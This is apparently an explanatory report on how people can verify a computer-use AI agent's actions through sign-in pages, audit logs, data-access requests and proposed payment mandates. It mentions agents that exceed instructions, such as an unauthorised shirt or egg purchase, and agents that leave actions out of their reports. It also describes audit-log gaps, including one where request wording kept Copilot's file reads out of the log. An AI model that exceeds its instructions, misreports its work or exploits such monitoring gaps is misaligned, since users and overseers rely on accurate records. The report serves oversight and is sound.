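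Times were much more dependable. The researchers managed to falsify them on only two sites. After all their changes, the times were the only reliable details left on 45 of the 71 sites.

Bhattacharya and colleagues rank times as weak evidence because they depend on people remembering when they used an account. Someone checking an agent can instead get the start and end of its session from the agent's trace and look for entries between those times. A deliberately disguised device is also less of a worry when users are checking their own agent's work, not looking for an intruder.

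An accurate time may not show when someone used a device. According to Google's *See devices with account access*, the time on its list is when the device or session last communicated with Google's systems, which may have been an automatic background sync. An unused tablet could therefore show a time in the middle of the agent's session. Google may also start a separate session when someone re-enters a password, opens a private browser window or gives an app access to account data, so one task could produce several entries.

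### How people respond to sign-in notices

Users have to check a log themselves, but they receive notices automatically, like card alerts. In the survey, 37 of the 71 sites sent notices, and 30 of those did not send one for every access.

Many services send notices only for sign-ins that look unusual. In *Was This You?*, Sahin, Sahin and Li (2025) tried to trigger such notices on 50 popular sites. They used each account from the same device for two weeks, then signed in on a new device that appeared to be in Lithuania. Thirty-four sites sent notices, a higher share than in the 2026 survey, although the two studies covered different sites. An agent that signs in from a remote browser might trigger similar notices, but one working in the user's own browser probably would not.

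A sign-in notice doesn't always help the user identify the sign-in. Sahin and colleagues collected 21 distinct notices, and five gave no details of the sign-in. Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, collected 72 notices from real services. Of these, 78 per cent gave the time and 63 per cent named the browser, but only 9 per cent suggested looking at the account's activity page.

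Markert and colleagues then tested how people react to sign-in notices. They recruited 625 people in the United States for what looked like a study of mental rotation, and analysed the 229 who finished and gave usable answers. Each participant opened an account on the study's website. One group of 110 received a notice after signing in themselves, and none of them changed their password. The other 119 received an unexpected notice a week after opening the account, with details typical of an attacker's sign-in. Both groups had two days to respond.

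Only 26 of the 119, or 22 per cent, changed their password. Most of the group understood that a new sign-in had taken place, so misunderstanding the message was not the main reason so few did. Some participants said they had reacted spontaneously, and others distrusted the email or didn't know what to do. Eleven said they had signed in themselves, although they had not. Markert and colleagues expect more people would act to protect an account they valued.

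None of these studies involved agents. Agents could make notices easier to dismiss, because a user who knows that one is working can attribute any sign-in to it, even an intruder's. Notifying users of every sign-in would give a more complete record, but only 9 per cent of Markert and colleagues' participants wanted that, and the researchers warn that very frequent notices lead to fatigue.

*Who Is Trying to Access My Account?* (2025) found that 46 per cent of users suspected that notices about sign-ins a service considers risky might be phishing (fake messages meant to steal passwords or other details). Even so, 65 per cent logged in to check for suspicious activity and did nothing more if they found none. That response is reasonable only if the page they check is complete, and the 2026 survey found that many pages were not.

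### Can people use the pages?

In a 2026 laboratory study, *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues tested whether people could work out what had happened to an account from its notices and security pages. They asked 31 people to find a simulated intruder's access to test accounts on Google, PayPal and LinkedIn and to secure the accounts. In each account, the intruder had used the password to add a passkey, a credential stored on a device that lets its holder sign in without a password. Seven of the participants were consultants who help clients with such problems at the clinic.

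No participant fully secured an account without help, and each needed help twice on average. Twenty of the 31 needed help to identify the intruder's passkey. On Google, the two passkeys had the same label, and one participant thought they were a single passkey for two devices.

Participants looked for the intruder's sessions mainly by device type, because the account holder used a MacBook and the intruder used an iPhone. Someone whose agent works in the same browser as they do would not see that difference.

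Google listed both open and ended sessions and marked the ended ones as signed out. PayPal and LinkedIn listed only open sessions. If an agent paid someone through PayPal and then signed out, its session would disappear from the list, so the user would have to look for the payment on PayPal's activity page.

Google's screens for reviewing account security also misled people. One version showed "No recent changes" under security settings even though the intruder had added a passkey, and one participant took this as good news. Of the 13 people who completed the screens, six thought the account was secure and saw no need to check passkeys. A user who relied on the same summary could miss a security setting that an agent had changed by mistake.

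The scenario was demanding, and participants worked on unfamiliar test accounts. Someone checking an agent may have a simpler question, such as whether it is still signed in. But the participants may have been more capable than the average user. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 14 had technical degrees.

### Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta compared

According to Google's *Use Security Checkup to get prepared*, its device list covers devices that are signed in now or have been in the last 28 days. In the survey, session logs often showed only sessions that had started within the past 28 to 60 days. A user who might need the evidence later should save a copy soon after the agent finishes.

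The table's entries for Microsoft, Apple and Meta come from the 2023 and 2026 studies. They describe the pages as the researchers found them between August 2022 and July 2025, so some details may have changed.

| Company | What the pages showed | Retention | What users could remove | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Devices, sessions and recent security events | 28 days for signed-out devices | Users can sign out a device, but the entry stays with a "Signed out" label | Times may reflect background syncing |
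| Microsoft | "Recent Activity", a device log and several activity logs | Neither study gives a period | Neither study describes removal | Sign-ins to Outlook and other affiliated sites missing from "Recent Activity" |
| Apple | Apple devices, with model and serial number | Neither study gives a period | Devices | Browser sign-ins missing from the device list; no times on the list in 2023 |
| Meta (Facebook) | Sessions, logins, devices and account activity | Neither study gives a period | Entries in the activity log | Two login logs disagreed; no record of who read messages |

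Apple's device list covers only Apple devices on which someone has signed in through the operating system, so it is a poor place to look for an agent that works in a browser. In the 2023 tests, a browser sign-in to iCloud triggered an email with the date and time, so the user's mailbox may hold evidence missing from the device list.

If someone uses the same email address for Facebook and Instagram, Meta's shared account page shows sessions from both. Microsoft's shared log did not identify which affiliated site a person had signed in to. An entry in a shared record may therefore show that someone used the account but not which service the agent used.

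Activity logs are also weaker evidence when users can delete entries. Facebook lets users delete individual entries, and the video site Dailymotion lets them clear the whole log. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing on the site or that someone deleted the entries.

### What a sign-in entry leaves out

Most of these interfaces would provide little evidence of an agent's work even if they were perfectly accurate. Of the 200 notices and logs in the 2026 survey, 132 were limited to sign-ins, devices and security events. In the kettle task, a sign-in log would look the same whether the agent bought the right kettle, the wrong one or none.

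In the case of the $31 eggs, an accurate sign-in log would have shown sign-ins that Fowler expected, because he had given Operator access to his Instacart account. It would not have shown the order.

Reading leaves even less evidence. One client in the 2023 study said that an abuser had been logged in to her Facebook account and reading her messages. Facebook's security pages could have helped her find his device, but its log of account activity did not show whether anyone had read the messages. An agent's trace remains the better source for what it read.

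Sign-in pages are more useful for narrower questions. A list of open sessions can show whether an agent's remote browser is still signed in after the task, and often lets the user end that session. This matters for tools like ChatGPT agent, whose cookies persist between sessions. A security log may also show that the password or recovery details changed while the agent was working. The user can make both checks without knowing what the agent bought or wrote.

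In 2023, Daffalla and colleagues suggested that services could provide fuller records by summarising what happened in each session, including whether someone read messages or changed security settings. In their passkey study, they proposed linking each session to the method used to sign in and the security changes made during it.

A session summary would be much closer to a record of an agent's work, but anyone who got into the account could read it too. An abusive partner could use it to follow everything the account holder did.

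## Which fuller records exist, and who can obtain them?

Account holders see only a selection of what a service records about them. An organisation that pays for a service can often see more, because its administrators can open an audit log covering many kinds of action by every member. Private users rarely have such a log, but they can download some of their account data and, in Europe, have a legal right to request the data a company holds about them.

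Suppose an employee asks an agent to use her work account to email a supplier, share a price list and move a meeting. If the agent also shares a second file by mistake and leaves that out of its report, an administrator can find it by listing everything her account did during the session.

### Google Workspace

Google Workspace is the paid version of Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Google products for organisations. Administrators read its logs in the Admin console, the website where they manage the organisation's accounts. Google lists more than 30 sources of log data there, including changes to calendar events, Drive activity and sign-ins.

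For most of these logs, Google also publishes the usual lag and the retention period.

| Log or report | Lag | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Drive and Chat events | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
| Sign-ins | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
| Changes to user accounts | Tens of minutes | 6 months |
| Calendar events | Tens of minutes, sometimes a couple of hours | 6 months |
| Token events | A couple of hours | 6 months |
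| Email log search | Not stated | 30 days |
| Summary reports on Gmail and Drive | 1 to 3 days | Generally 6 months |

Ten minutes after the employee's session, an administrator might find the email and the shared file but no change to the calendar, and wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to move the meeting.

Token events matter when an agent connects the account to another program. A token is a digital key that lets a program use an account without its password. If the agent approves the wrong program, that program could read the employee's data for a couple of hours before the token log shows the approval.

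Summary reports are too slow and too general to check a single session. They give totals, such as the number of files people edited, and a total would hardly change if an agent edited one extra file.

Email log search lets an administrator trace what happened to a message after it was sent, which helps establish whether it was delivered. A Sent folder doesn't show this. The search covers 30 days, compared with six months for most logs. If a supplier complains after six weeks that an emailed order never arrived, the administrator may still find a record in the Gmail log that it was sent, but can no longer trace the message.

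Administrators cannot delete log data or change how long it remains available. The logs are therefore stronger evidence than a mailbox, where anyone using the account can empty the trash. Because an organisation cannot extend the six-month retention period, it has to save its own copy of any entries it may need later.

Google warns of a small chance that some entries will arrive later than the published times and says that, in rare cases, the logs might not report an event at all. It doesn't say how often either happens. If an entry is still missing a day later, that is good evidence that the action didn't happen, but it isn't proof, because the logs might have missed the event.

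Which logs a Google Workspace administrator can search depends on the organisation's edition, the administrator's privileges and the type of data. The employee would normally have to ask the administrator to search them.

### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 puts records from Exchange and many other products into one audit log. Microsoft's *Search the audit log* says entries for core services, such as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, typically appear 60 to 90 minutes after the event. Entries for other services may take longer, and Microsoft doesn't commit to a time because faults elsewhere can delay them.

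According to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, Microsoft published a table of specific delays, ranging from up to 30 minutes to up to 24 hours, until April 2022, when it replaced the table with the current wording.

Some of Microsoft's other logs are faster. In April 2025 ogmini (2025), a blogger on digital forensics, timed a sign-in to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and its entry was in Entra's sign-in log less than four minutes later. This was a single successful sign-in, so the delay may not be typical. Microsoft's instructions for that log recommend waiting five minutes.

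The retention period depends on the licence, which may differ between employees. Records for most users are kept for 180 days. For users with an E5 licence, one of the more expensive plans, records from Exchange, SharePoint and Entra are kept for a year. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, notes that E5 customers can buy an add-on that extends retention to ten years. It recommends keeping some kinds of log data for at least seven years.

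Microsoft sells the log in a basic version, Audit (Standard), and a fuller one, Audit (Premium). According to Microsoft, Standard comes with several common plans, including Microsoft 365 E3 and Business Premium, while Premium requires E5 or an add-on. Jess-Q (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, said that the cheaper Business Basic plan also includes Standard at no extra cost. A small firm may therefore already have a searchable log.

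Only people with one of two audit roles can search the audit log. Auditing is on by default for enterprise customers, but an administrator can turn it off, and Microsoft notes that mailbox events for some users may be missing from searches even when it is on. An administrator who finds nothing about an agent's email should first check that auditing was on during the session.

A search can also miss entries that are in the log. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* describes a command that returned only 120 records unless the administrator added a particular option, even if many more matched. Microsoft's documentation did not mention this. On a busy account, the results could omit the entry for an agent's action, so an administrator who gets exactly 120 results should suspect that some are missing.

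### GitHub and Slack

GitHub, where companies keep much of their code, has an audit log that shows who did what, in which project and when, and the country the action came from. Only an organisation's owners can open it, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. The log covers the past 180 days, but searches show three months by default, so an owner looking for an older session has to enter the dates.

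GitHub keeps Git events for a much shorter time, seven days. These events record people copying code from a project or uploading changes to it. If a manager learns two weeks later that an agent uploaded faulty code, the audit log will no longer contain the Git event, though the project's change history may still show the upload.

Exports of Git events also leave out events started in a web browser. If someone approves a proposed change on GitHub's website, GitHub adds the change to the main code, but the export has no Git event for it. A computer-use agent generally works through the website, so the export would miss much of what it does. The export could list every upload the human programmers made from their own computers and none of the agent's.

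The log is also selective about issues, the notes people write about bugs and planned work. Its category for them covers only deletions, so if an agent opened ten unwanted issues, the owner would have to look at the project's page to find them.

Slack, a workplace messaging service, offers audit logs only with its Enterprise subscriptions, and only to the organisation's owners and members with an audit-log role. They can view the log, download it or connect it to monitoring software. Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* explains that the connection is read-only, so software that uses it cannot add or change entries.

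The log doesn't show what people wrote, so an administrator checking whether an agent had told a colleague the right delivery date would need the message itself. Slack also says that the connection supports only some of the possible events and that its published list of events is incomplete. Someone who finds no entry for an action may therefore be unable to tell whether Slack records that action at all.

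Neither GitHub nor Slack states how long new entries take to appear. Slack's older help page *Audit logs on Enterprise Grid* says the data goes back to mid-March 2018, when Slack introduced the connection, which implies that Slack keeps it for years. Exports of members' searches cover only the last 90 days.

| Service | Lag | Retention | Who can open the log | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
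| Google Workspace | Minutes for most logs, a few hours for some | Mostly 6 months | Administrators with the right privileges | Access varies with the edition |
| Microsoft 365 | Typically 60 to 90 minutes for core services, without guarantee | 180 days, or 1 year for main services with E5 | People with an audit role | Basic log in common business plans; fuller log with E5 or an add-on |
| GitHub | Not stated | 180 days; 7 days for Git events | Organisation owners | Enterprise Cloud for access by other software |
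| Slack | Not stated | Back to March 2018, on an older page; 90 days for search exports | Owners and audit-log administrators | Enterprise |

### The mail log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials, and the intrusion was discovered only through a log that Microsoft sold as a premium feature. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the hackers, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. It describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government.

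The attackers used a Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that a service accepts as evidence that a user has already signed in. Exchange therefore treated them as the account holders, as it would treat a computer-use agent working in a user's session.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, for unusual patterns. The rule had raised false alarms before, and these alerts could have been normal activity, but the team investigated and told Microsoft the next day. By then the attackers had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails.

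The department could see MailItemsAccessed only because it had bought the G5 licence, the government counterpart of E5, which includes Audit (Premium). CISA and the FBI wrote in their advisory *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (12 July 2023) that they knew of no other audit log that would have detected the activity.

SC Media quotes Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, who helped an affected customer with the cheaper E3 licence. Microsoft had told the customer about the unauthorised access, but Adair's team could find no evidence of it in the customer's data.

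Microsoft responded in July 2023 with *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, in which it promised Standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data that had required Premium. It also raised the default retention from 90 to 180 days. The changes began to reach customers that September. The inquiry later recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge.

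MailItemsAccessed is useful for checking agents because it records reading, which order histories and Sent folders don't show. If an agent says it read all 40 of a supplier's emails before summarising them, an administrator can compare the claim with the log. An entry shows only that a program accessed the message, not that the model used its contents.

### Two weeks of missing logs

In September 2024 a fault at Microsoft destroyed part of the log data that customers relied on. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes the company's review, which dates the start to 2 September at 23:00 UTC. Microsoft's fix for a problem in its log collection service had triggered a bug in the software that uploads log data from its machines. Engineers noticed on 5 September. Two weeks later they began restarting the software at intervals, which only partly solved the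 problem. Customers cannot recover some of the data.

Accounts differ on how long it lasted. The notice to customers, which Business Insider reported first, gave 2 to 19 September. *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*, by the cloud security vendor Mitiga, gives an end date of 3 October for some services.

Microsoft told customers that the fault affected only the collection of log events, so people could keep signing in and working while parts of the record were lost. If an agent had been using an employee's account that week, some of its sign-ins might have left no entry in Entra, and the log itself would not have shown an administrator that anything was missing.

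Microsoft acknowledged that the loss also affected Sentinel and Purview, which receive Entra's logs and which many administrators use to search for suspicious activity. An administrator who found no sign-in in Entra and then checked Purview would have searched the same incomplete data twice. A separate company's records, such as the supplier's copy of an email, would not have had the same gap.

Customers also had to know about the gap. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had contacted everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two customers who had lost data and had not been contacted.

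### Files that Copilot read without a trace

The fault reported in August 2025 concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's documents. When someone asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log should show that it read the file for them.

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found on 4 July 2025 that the audit log did not always record Copilot's access to a file. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that if he asked Copilot to summarize a file and leave out the link to it, the log didn't show the access. He noticed the missing entries while trying to generate logs to test one of his company's products.

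Published descriptions of the fault vary slightly. Korman writes that the audit log was empty. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says that the events for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, were missing some of their contents. If the last two are right, an administrator could have seen that an employee had used Copilot, but not which file it had read.

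Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which rated it "important". Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that it had no plans to inform customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier. An organisation that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have an incomplete log for that period without knowing it.

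Korman's company sells security products, so it benefits from attention to such faults, but the other two accounts accept his description and Microsoft changed the software. How often the gap occurred in ordinary use is unknown. The case is unusual because the completeness of the record depended on the wording of the request. A user who told an assistant to "keep it short and leave out the links" could have removed the evidence without meaning to.

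Within weeks, Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported another gap, this time in a Microsoft product that organisations use to build their own AI agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings in ways that Microsoft says it records, and searched the log 24 hours later. Four types of event were missing, including removing the requirement that people sign in to use the agent and switching off a separate log of its conversations.

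Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025, and all four types appeared when it repeated the test in October. In November, two were missing again. Datadog still found them unreliable when it published its account in March 2026, while Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but anyone with access to Copilot Studio can repeat its test.

An organisation that checked its log only once, in October, would have been wrong about its contents a month later. Microsoft's documentation was also unreliable about what the log contained, so an administrator who plans to rely on a type of entry should perform the action and check whether the entry appears.

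### What a private user can ask for

Someone whose agent works in a personal account usually has no administrator to ask. The nearest substitute is an export of account data, such as the order files that Amazon and eBay supply. Google provides exports through Takeout and says a large one may take many days to finish.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to answer people's requests for their data. Article 15 gives people a right of access to the data a company holds about them. Article 20 gives them a right to data portability, meaning a copy of the data that other software can read.

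| | Article 15, access | Article 20, portability |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must supply | A copy of the personal data, with details such as its purposes, its recipients and how long the company will keep it | The data the person provided, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format |
| When it applies | Whenever the company processes the person's data | When the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract |
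| Time to respond | One month, extendable by two more | One month, extendable by two more |

The month starts when the company receives the request. The company can take two further months if requests are complex or numerous, but it has to tell the person within the first month and give its reasons. A request that arrives on 7 October should get an answer by 7 November, or by 7 January if the company extends the deadline. The answer is normally free. The company can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking.

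These periods are too long for correcting most mistakes. European consumers generally have 14 days after delivery to return something they bought online, so the user who received the wrong kettle could lose that right before the shop had to reply. An access request is better suited to a dispute that has already begun, such as one over whether the agent cancelled a subscription in March.

Article 15 is the broader right for this purpose. Article 20 covers data a person has "provided", which European data protection authorities have interpreted to include data that a service observes, such as activity logs and search histories. However, it applies only to data processed on the basis of consent or a contract. Companies often keep sign-in records for security on a different legal ground, so only Article 15 covers them.

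A June 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice supports asking for log entries. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned that its staff had looked at his data, and he asked who had done so, when and why. The court held that Article 15 entitled him to know the dates and purposes. He was entitled to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the bank had to take account of the employees' rights.

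The case concerned the bank's staff, not someone using the customer's account, but the reasoning suggests that a company cannot refuse a request just because the data is in an internal log. A user might ask a streaming company for "all records of changes to my subscription between 1 and 7 March, with times". A specific request like this is easier to answer, and the company is less able to respond with only a standard file.

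The right covers only what the company still has. If a service deletes its sign-in records after 28 days, a request made after that won't recover them. The right also doesn't require a company to create records it never kept, so it cannot fill a gap like the one in Copilot's log.

The United Kingdom kept both rights after Brexit. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but some states do. In California, a business covered by the state's privacy law has 45 days to answer a request and can extend that once by another 45. Payment data has separate rules in Europe and the United States, but a bank's app is usually a quicker source.

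### How complete are exported files?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which researchers carried out a known set of purchases, emails or payments, requested the export and counted what was missing. Social media researchers do use files that volunteers have downloaded from their accounts, but they often treat the files as correct and use them to test people's memories. This can show that people misjudge how much time they spend online, but not what the files leave out.

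The evidence on how complete personal exports are comes from related cases, such as GitHub's exports and the inaccurate sign-in pages in Bhattacharya and colleagues' survey. An export drawn from the same data as those pages could have the same errors. Neither case shows what percentage of the records a personal export would include.

A small test could also fail to reveal that an export omits records. Suppose someone sends 50 emails from a test account and finds all 50 in the export. If each email has an independent chance p of being left out, the probability of finding all 50 is (1 − p)^50. This is still 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent, so the export could still omit about one email in 17. To rule out an omission rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the tester would need to send about 300 emails and find them all.

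The calculation assumes that omissions are scattered at random. Microsoft's losses in September 2024 came in a block, and the Copilot gap depended on how people phrased their requests. A test of 300 emails on a day without losses would have revealed neither. Tests spread over several weeks, with the agent working in its usual way, would be more informative than many actions in one afternoon.

Even without a study of the export's completeness, a user can partly check it by looking for purchases they remember making and messages they remember sending themselves around the same dates. If those are missing, the absence of the agent's action proves little.

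### The employee and the private user

An employee whose agent makes a mistake in a Google Workspace account can ask the administrator to search the logs the same afternoon. The administrator has a separate sign-in that the agent normally can't access, so the check also uses a separate channel. In Europe, employees can also send the employer an access request, since the employer usually decides how the organisation uses the data in work accounts.

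This advantage is smaller in small firms, where the person who runs the agent may also be the administrator. An agent working in that person's browser may have the Admin console open in the next tab. The logs also reduce employees' privacy, because an administrator who can list everything an agent did can also list everything the employee did.

A user with a personal Gmail account has no Admin console. To check the same email, shared file and calendar change, the user would have to look in the Sent folder, the file's sharing settings and the calendar, which mainly show their current state. If the agent shared a file for an hour and then stopped sharing it, the settings would look as they did before the session, but an organisation's Drive log could still contain both changes.

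Some private users can get some of the fuller records by paying for a business subscription and acting as their own administrator. A freelancer on Microsoft 365 Business Basic would have a searchable log for 180 days, according to the forum moderator's answer. The freelancer would need to sign in as administrator on a device the agent doesn't use.

Even a large company's administrator can search only the services the company subscribes to, not the internal logs of Amazon, a streaming company or a bank. When an agent buys or cancels something through one of those companies, employees and private users alike can get only the records that the service chooses to show them or must hand over by law.

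## Can a record show that the agent, not the account holder, acted?

Most service-side records identify the account but not who was using it. When a computer-use agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in, the service normally records the agent's actions the same way it would record the user's. A service can distinguish the two more easily if the agent connects as a separate application or has its own account, but the consumer agents described so far mostly use the user's sign-in.

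### Why the entries look the same

When someone clicks "Place order", the browser sends the shop the order details and the cookie from the user's sign-in. If an agent clicks the button, the browser sends the same details and cookie, so the shop adds the order to the same history.

The blog Educated Guesswork describes a browser agent as "acting as you", because it uses the links, buttons and form fields a person would use. Sites don't have to add anything to support agents, and people can use an agent on a site even if its operator would prefer they didn't.

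An agent that works in a remote browser may leave more clues, such as an unfamiliar internet address in the sign-in log. These clues don't appear in an order history or Sent folder, and they are weak because device details are often misleading.

The account holder can often work out who acted from the time of the entry. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user makes two purchases a week at random times. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the chance that one of them falls within a ten-minute agent session is about 2 × 10 ÷ 10,080, or 0.2 per cent. If an order appears during the session and the user doesn't remember placing it, the agent is more likely to have placed it.

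The estimate fails if the user shops in another tab while the agent works, or if a spouse uses the same account. It also depends on the user's memory, so it may satisfy the user without persuading a shop or a bank.

### Three ways to connect an agent

| Arrangement | What the service's log can show | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shares the user's signed-in session | The user's account, the time and sometimes a device | Whether the user or the agent acted |
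| An application uses its own access token | The user's account and the application's name | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's account | Who gave the instruction, and whether a person also used the account |

When an application uses an access token, the user approves it once, and the service can then record the application's name next to the user's. But the approval may be weeks old, and it usually covers a type of access rather than a specific task. If a person can also send email by hand from the same application, the application's name in the log doesn't show that the AI model sent a given message.

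An agent's actions are easiest to attribute when it has its own account. Ash, the agent in the Proton Mail case, had its own address, so nobody would have mistaken its messages for those of its owner, Chris. But Chris could also open that mailbox on Proton's website, so the address alone could not prove that Ash had written a particular message. A separate account is also awkward for shopping, because the agent would need its own payment method and its orders would not appear in the user's history.

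### What Google's logs name

Google Workspace keeps separate logs for sign-ins and applications. According to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*, the login log records only that a sign-in took place, not which system performed it. An administrator therefore cannot tell from a login entry whether the employee or her agent typed the password.

The token log lists outside applications and the people who use them. If the employee's agent reads her calendar through a connected application, that application should appear in the log. If the agent opens the calendar in her browser, it needs no token, so an administrator who searched only the token log could wrongly conclude that no agent had accessed the account.

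Google identifies activity by its own assistant, Gemini, more precisely. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a "message content accessed" event, which Gmail logs when Gemini reads a message on a user's behalf. The entry gives the client type as "API", meaning software made the request directly, and lists Gemini as the application. An administrator can therefore see that the assistant read a supplier's email for the employee.

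The new event covers Gemini's access to messages. Another company's agent that reads the same email on the employee's screen would look like the employee in the records. Only administrators at organisations with an eligible licence can see the event.

### Microsoft and GitHub

Microsoft and GitHub also mark agents that use their own systems. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in the directory where organisations manage staff accounts. Administrators can list these agents and control their access separately from people's. An agent may act under its own identity or on behalf of a signed-in person.

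When GitHub's Copilot coding agent, introduced in 2025, proposes a change to a project, the change lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the work as co-author. A manager can see who wrote the code and who asked for it, whereas an order history cannot show whether an agent or the account holder made a purchase.

Neither system covers every agent on the service. If a programmer's computer-use agent edits a file on GitHub's website in the programmer's own session, GitHub records the change under the programmer's name. A label also helps only if the service records the event, and Datadog found that Microsoft's log omitted some changes to agents made in Copilot Studio.

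### Accurate records that do not connect

Labelling the agent would settle who clicked the button, but a dispute may be about what the user asked for. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway.

The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record contains the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set. The shop may also have accepted a valid access token from weeks earlier, because the agent provider never shared this task's limit with the shop.

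Luitel studied data breaches by following organisations through years of records. When an organisation's identifier changed or failed to match, its history split into incomplete pieces. The record of an agent's purchase can split in the same way if the shop recognises only the agent's provider and the payment service has a different label for the customer.

Operator's purchase of eggs is a close real-world parallel. OpenAI had Fowler's request, Instacart had the order and the card company had the charge, so an outsider settling the dispute would have needed records from all three.

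### The proposed task reference

Luitel proposes attaching a reference number to each request so that the same number appears in every company's record of the job. Engineers already use trace identifiers this way to follow an operation across computer systems.

The agent's provider would first turn the user's words into rules that other companies' software can apply. For the shirt, these might allow a 15-minute search and forbid buying. The user would approve the rules before the agent started. The provider would then digitally sign a record linking the user's account, the agent, the task and the rules, so that other companies could check who issued the record and whether anyone had altered it.

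At checkout, the shop would check the signature and compare the purchase with the rules. It would block the order for the shirt even if the agent's access token were valid. Each company would keep a record in which later changes could be detected, and the user would get a receipt in plain language. If the agent passed the job to another agent, the second agent would have to use the same reference and stay within the same limits.

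The reference would not authorize any purchase. Luitel also recommends that it contain no name or account number, expire quickly and be visible only to companies involved in the task, because even a random number could let companies track a person across services.

This is a design, and Luitel reports no trial of it. It would move some of the burden away from the user, who now has to compare an order with a request that the shop never saw. But the provider would write the rules and keep the original request, so it would hold much of the evidence in a dispute with the user. If a user approved a bad translation of the request without reading it, the record would also include that mistake with the user's signature.

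The design depends on agents presenting the reference. If a shop received an ordinary request without one, it could not tell whether the user had clicked the button or an agent had left out the reference.

Lawmakers and standards bodies have started to address parts of the problem. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop ways to verify that a user had authorized an agent. According to Luitel, the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

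NIST published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. Its proposed first project covers agents that work inside organisations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. From a shop's point of view, a consumer's shopping agent comes from such a source, so the first project would not cover the case with the fewest shared records.

### Nine days in July 2026

It can take days to match a service's records to a developer's, as it did after an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The events took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed them on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates OpenAI's finding that its own agents were the likely cause to 20 July, nine days after the events began and four days after the disclosure.

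Hugging Face knew that something had happened before OpenAI had tied it to particular software. The dates aren't enough to tell when Hugging Face's systems first recorded the activity, or how much of the delay came from missing identifiers rather than the time people took to investigate. Attribution was also harder here than in a household errand, where the user knows which agent was running. But OpenAI had its agents' traces and a large staff, while a shopper trying to match an agent's traces to a service's records normally has neither company's internal logs.

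### Payment credentials for agents

Card companies have begun to give agents their own credentials, which could help show whether the agent or the account holder made a purchase. These credentials build on the stand-in card numbers that phone wallets already use. A card company can tie such a number to one device or, in the newer schemes, to one agent.

| Scheme | What it adds | Who receives the evidence |
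|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025 | A stand-in card number for a registered agent | Mastercard and the card's issuer |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025 | Signed requests that let a shop recognise an approved agent | The shop |
| American Express's service for agent purchases | A check of the agent's identity when it buys | American Express |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 | Signed records of what the user allowed | The shop and the payment companies |

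AP2 comes closest to Luitel's proposal. The version Google published in 2025 uses signed records called mandates. If the user is present at the purchase, a cart mandate records the exact items and price the user approved. If the user will be away, an intent mandate sets limits in advance. A payment mandate shows the card network and issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

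Suppose the user's intent mandate specifies a kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and costs no more than $40, and the agent buys a half-litre one. An investigator could not identify the mistake from the order history alone, but could do so by comparing the purchase with the mandate.

Even with signed mandates, AP2 does not specify who bears a loss, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later, according to Luitel. If a payment company deleted a mandate after a month, it would not help a user who noticed the charge on a later statement.

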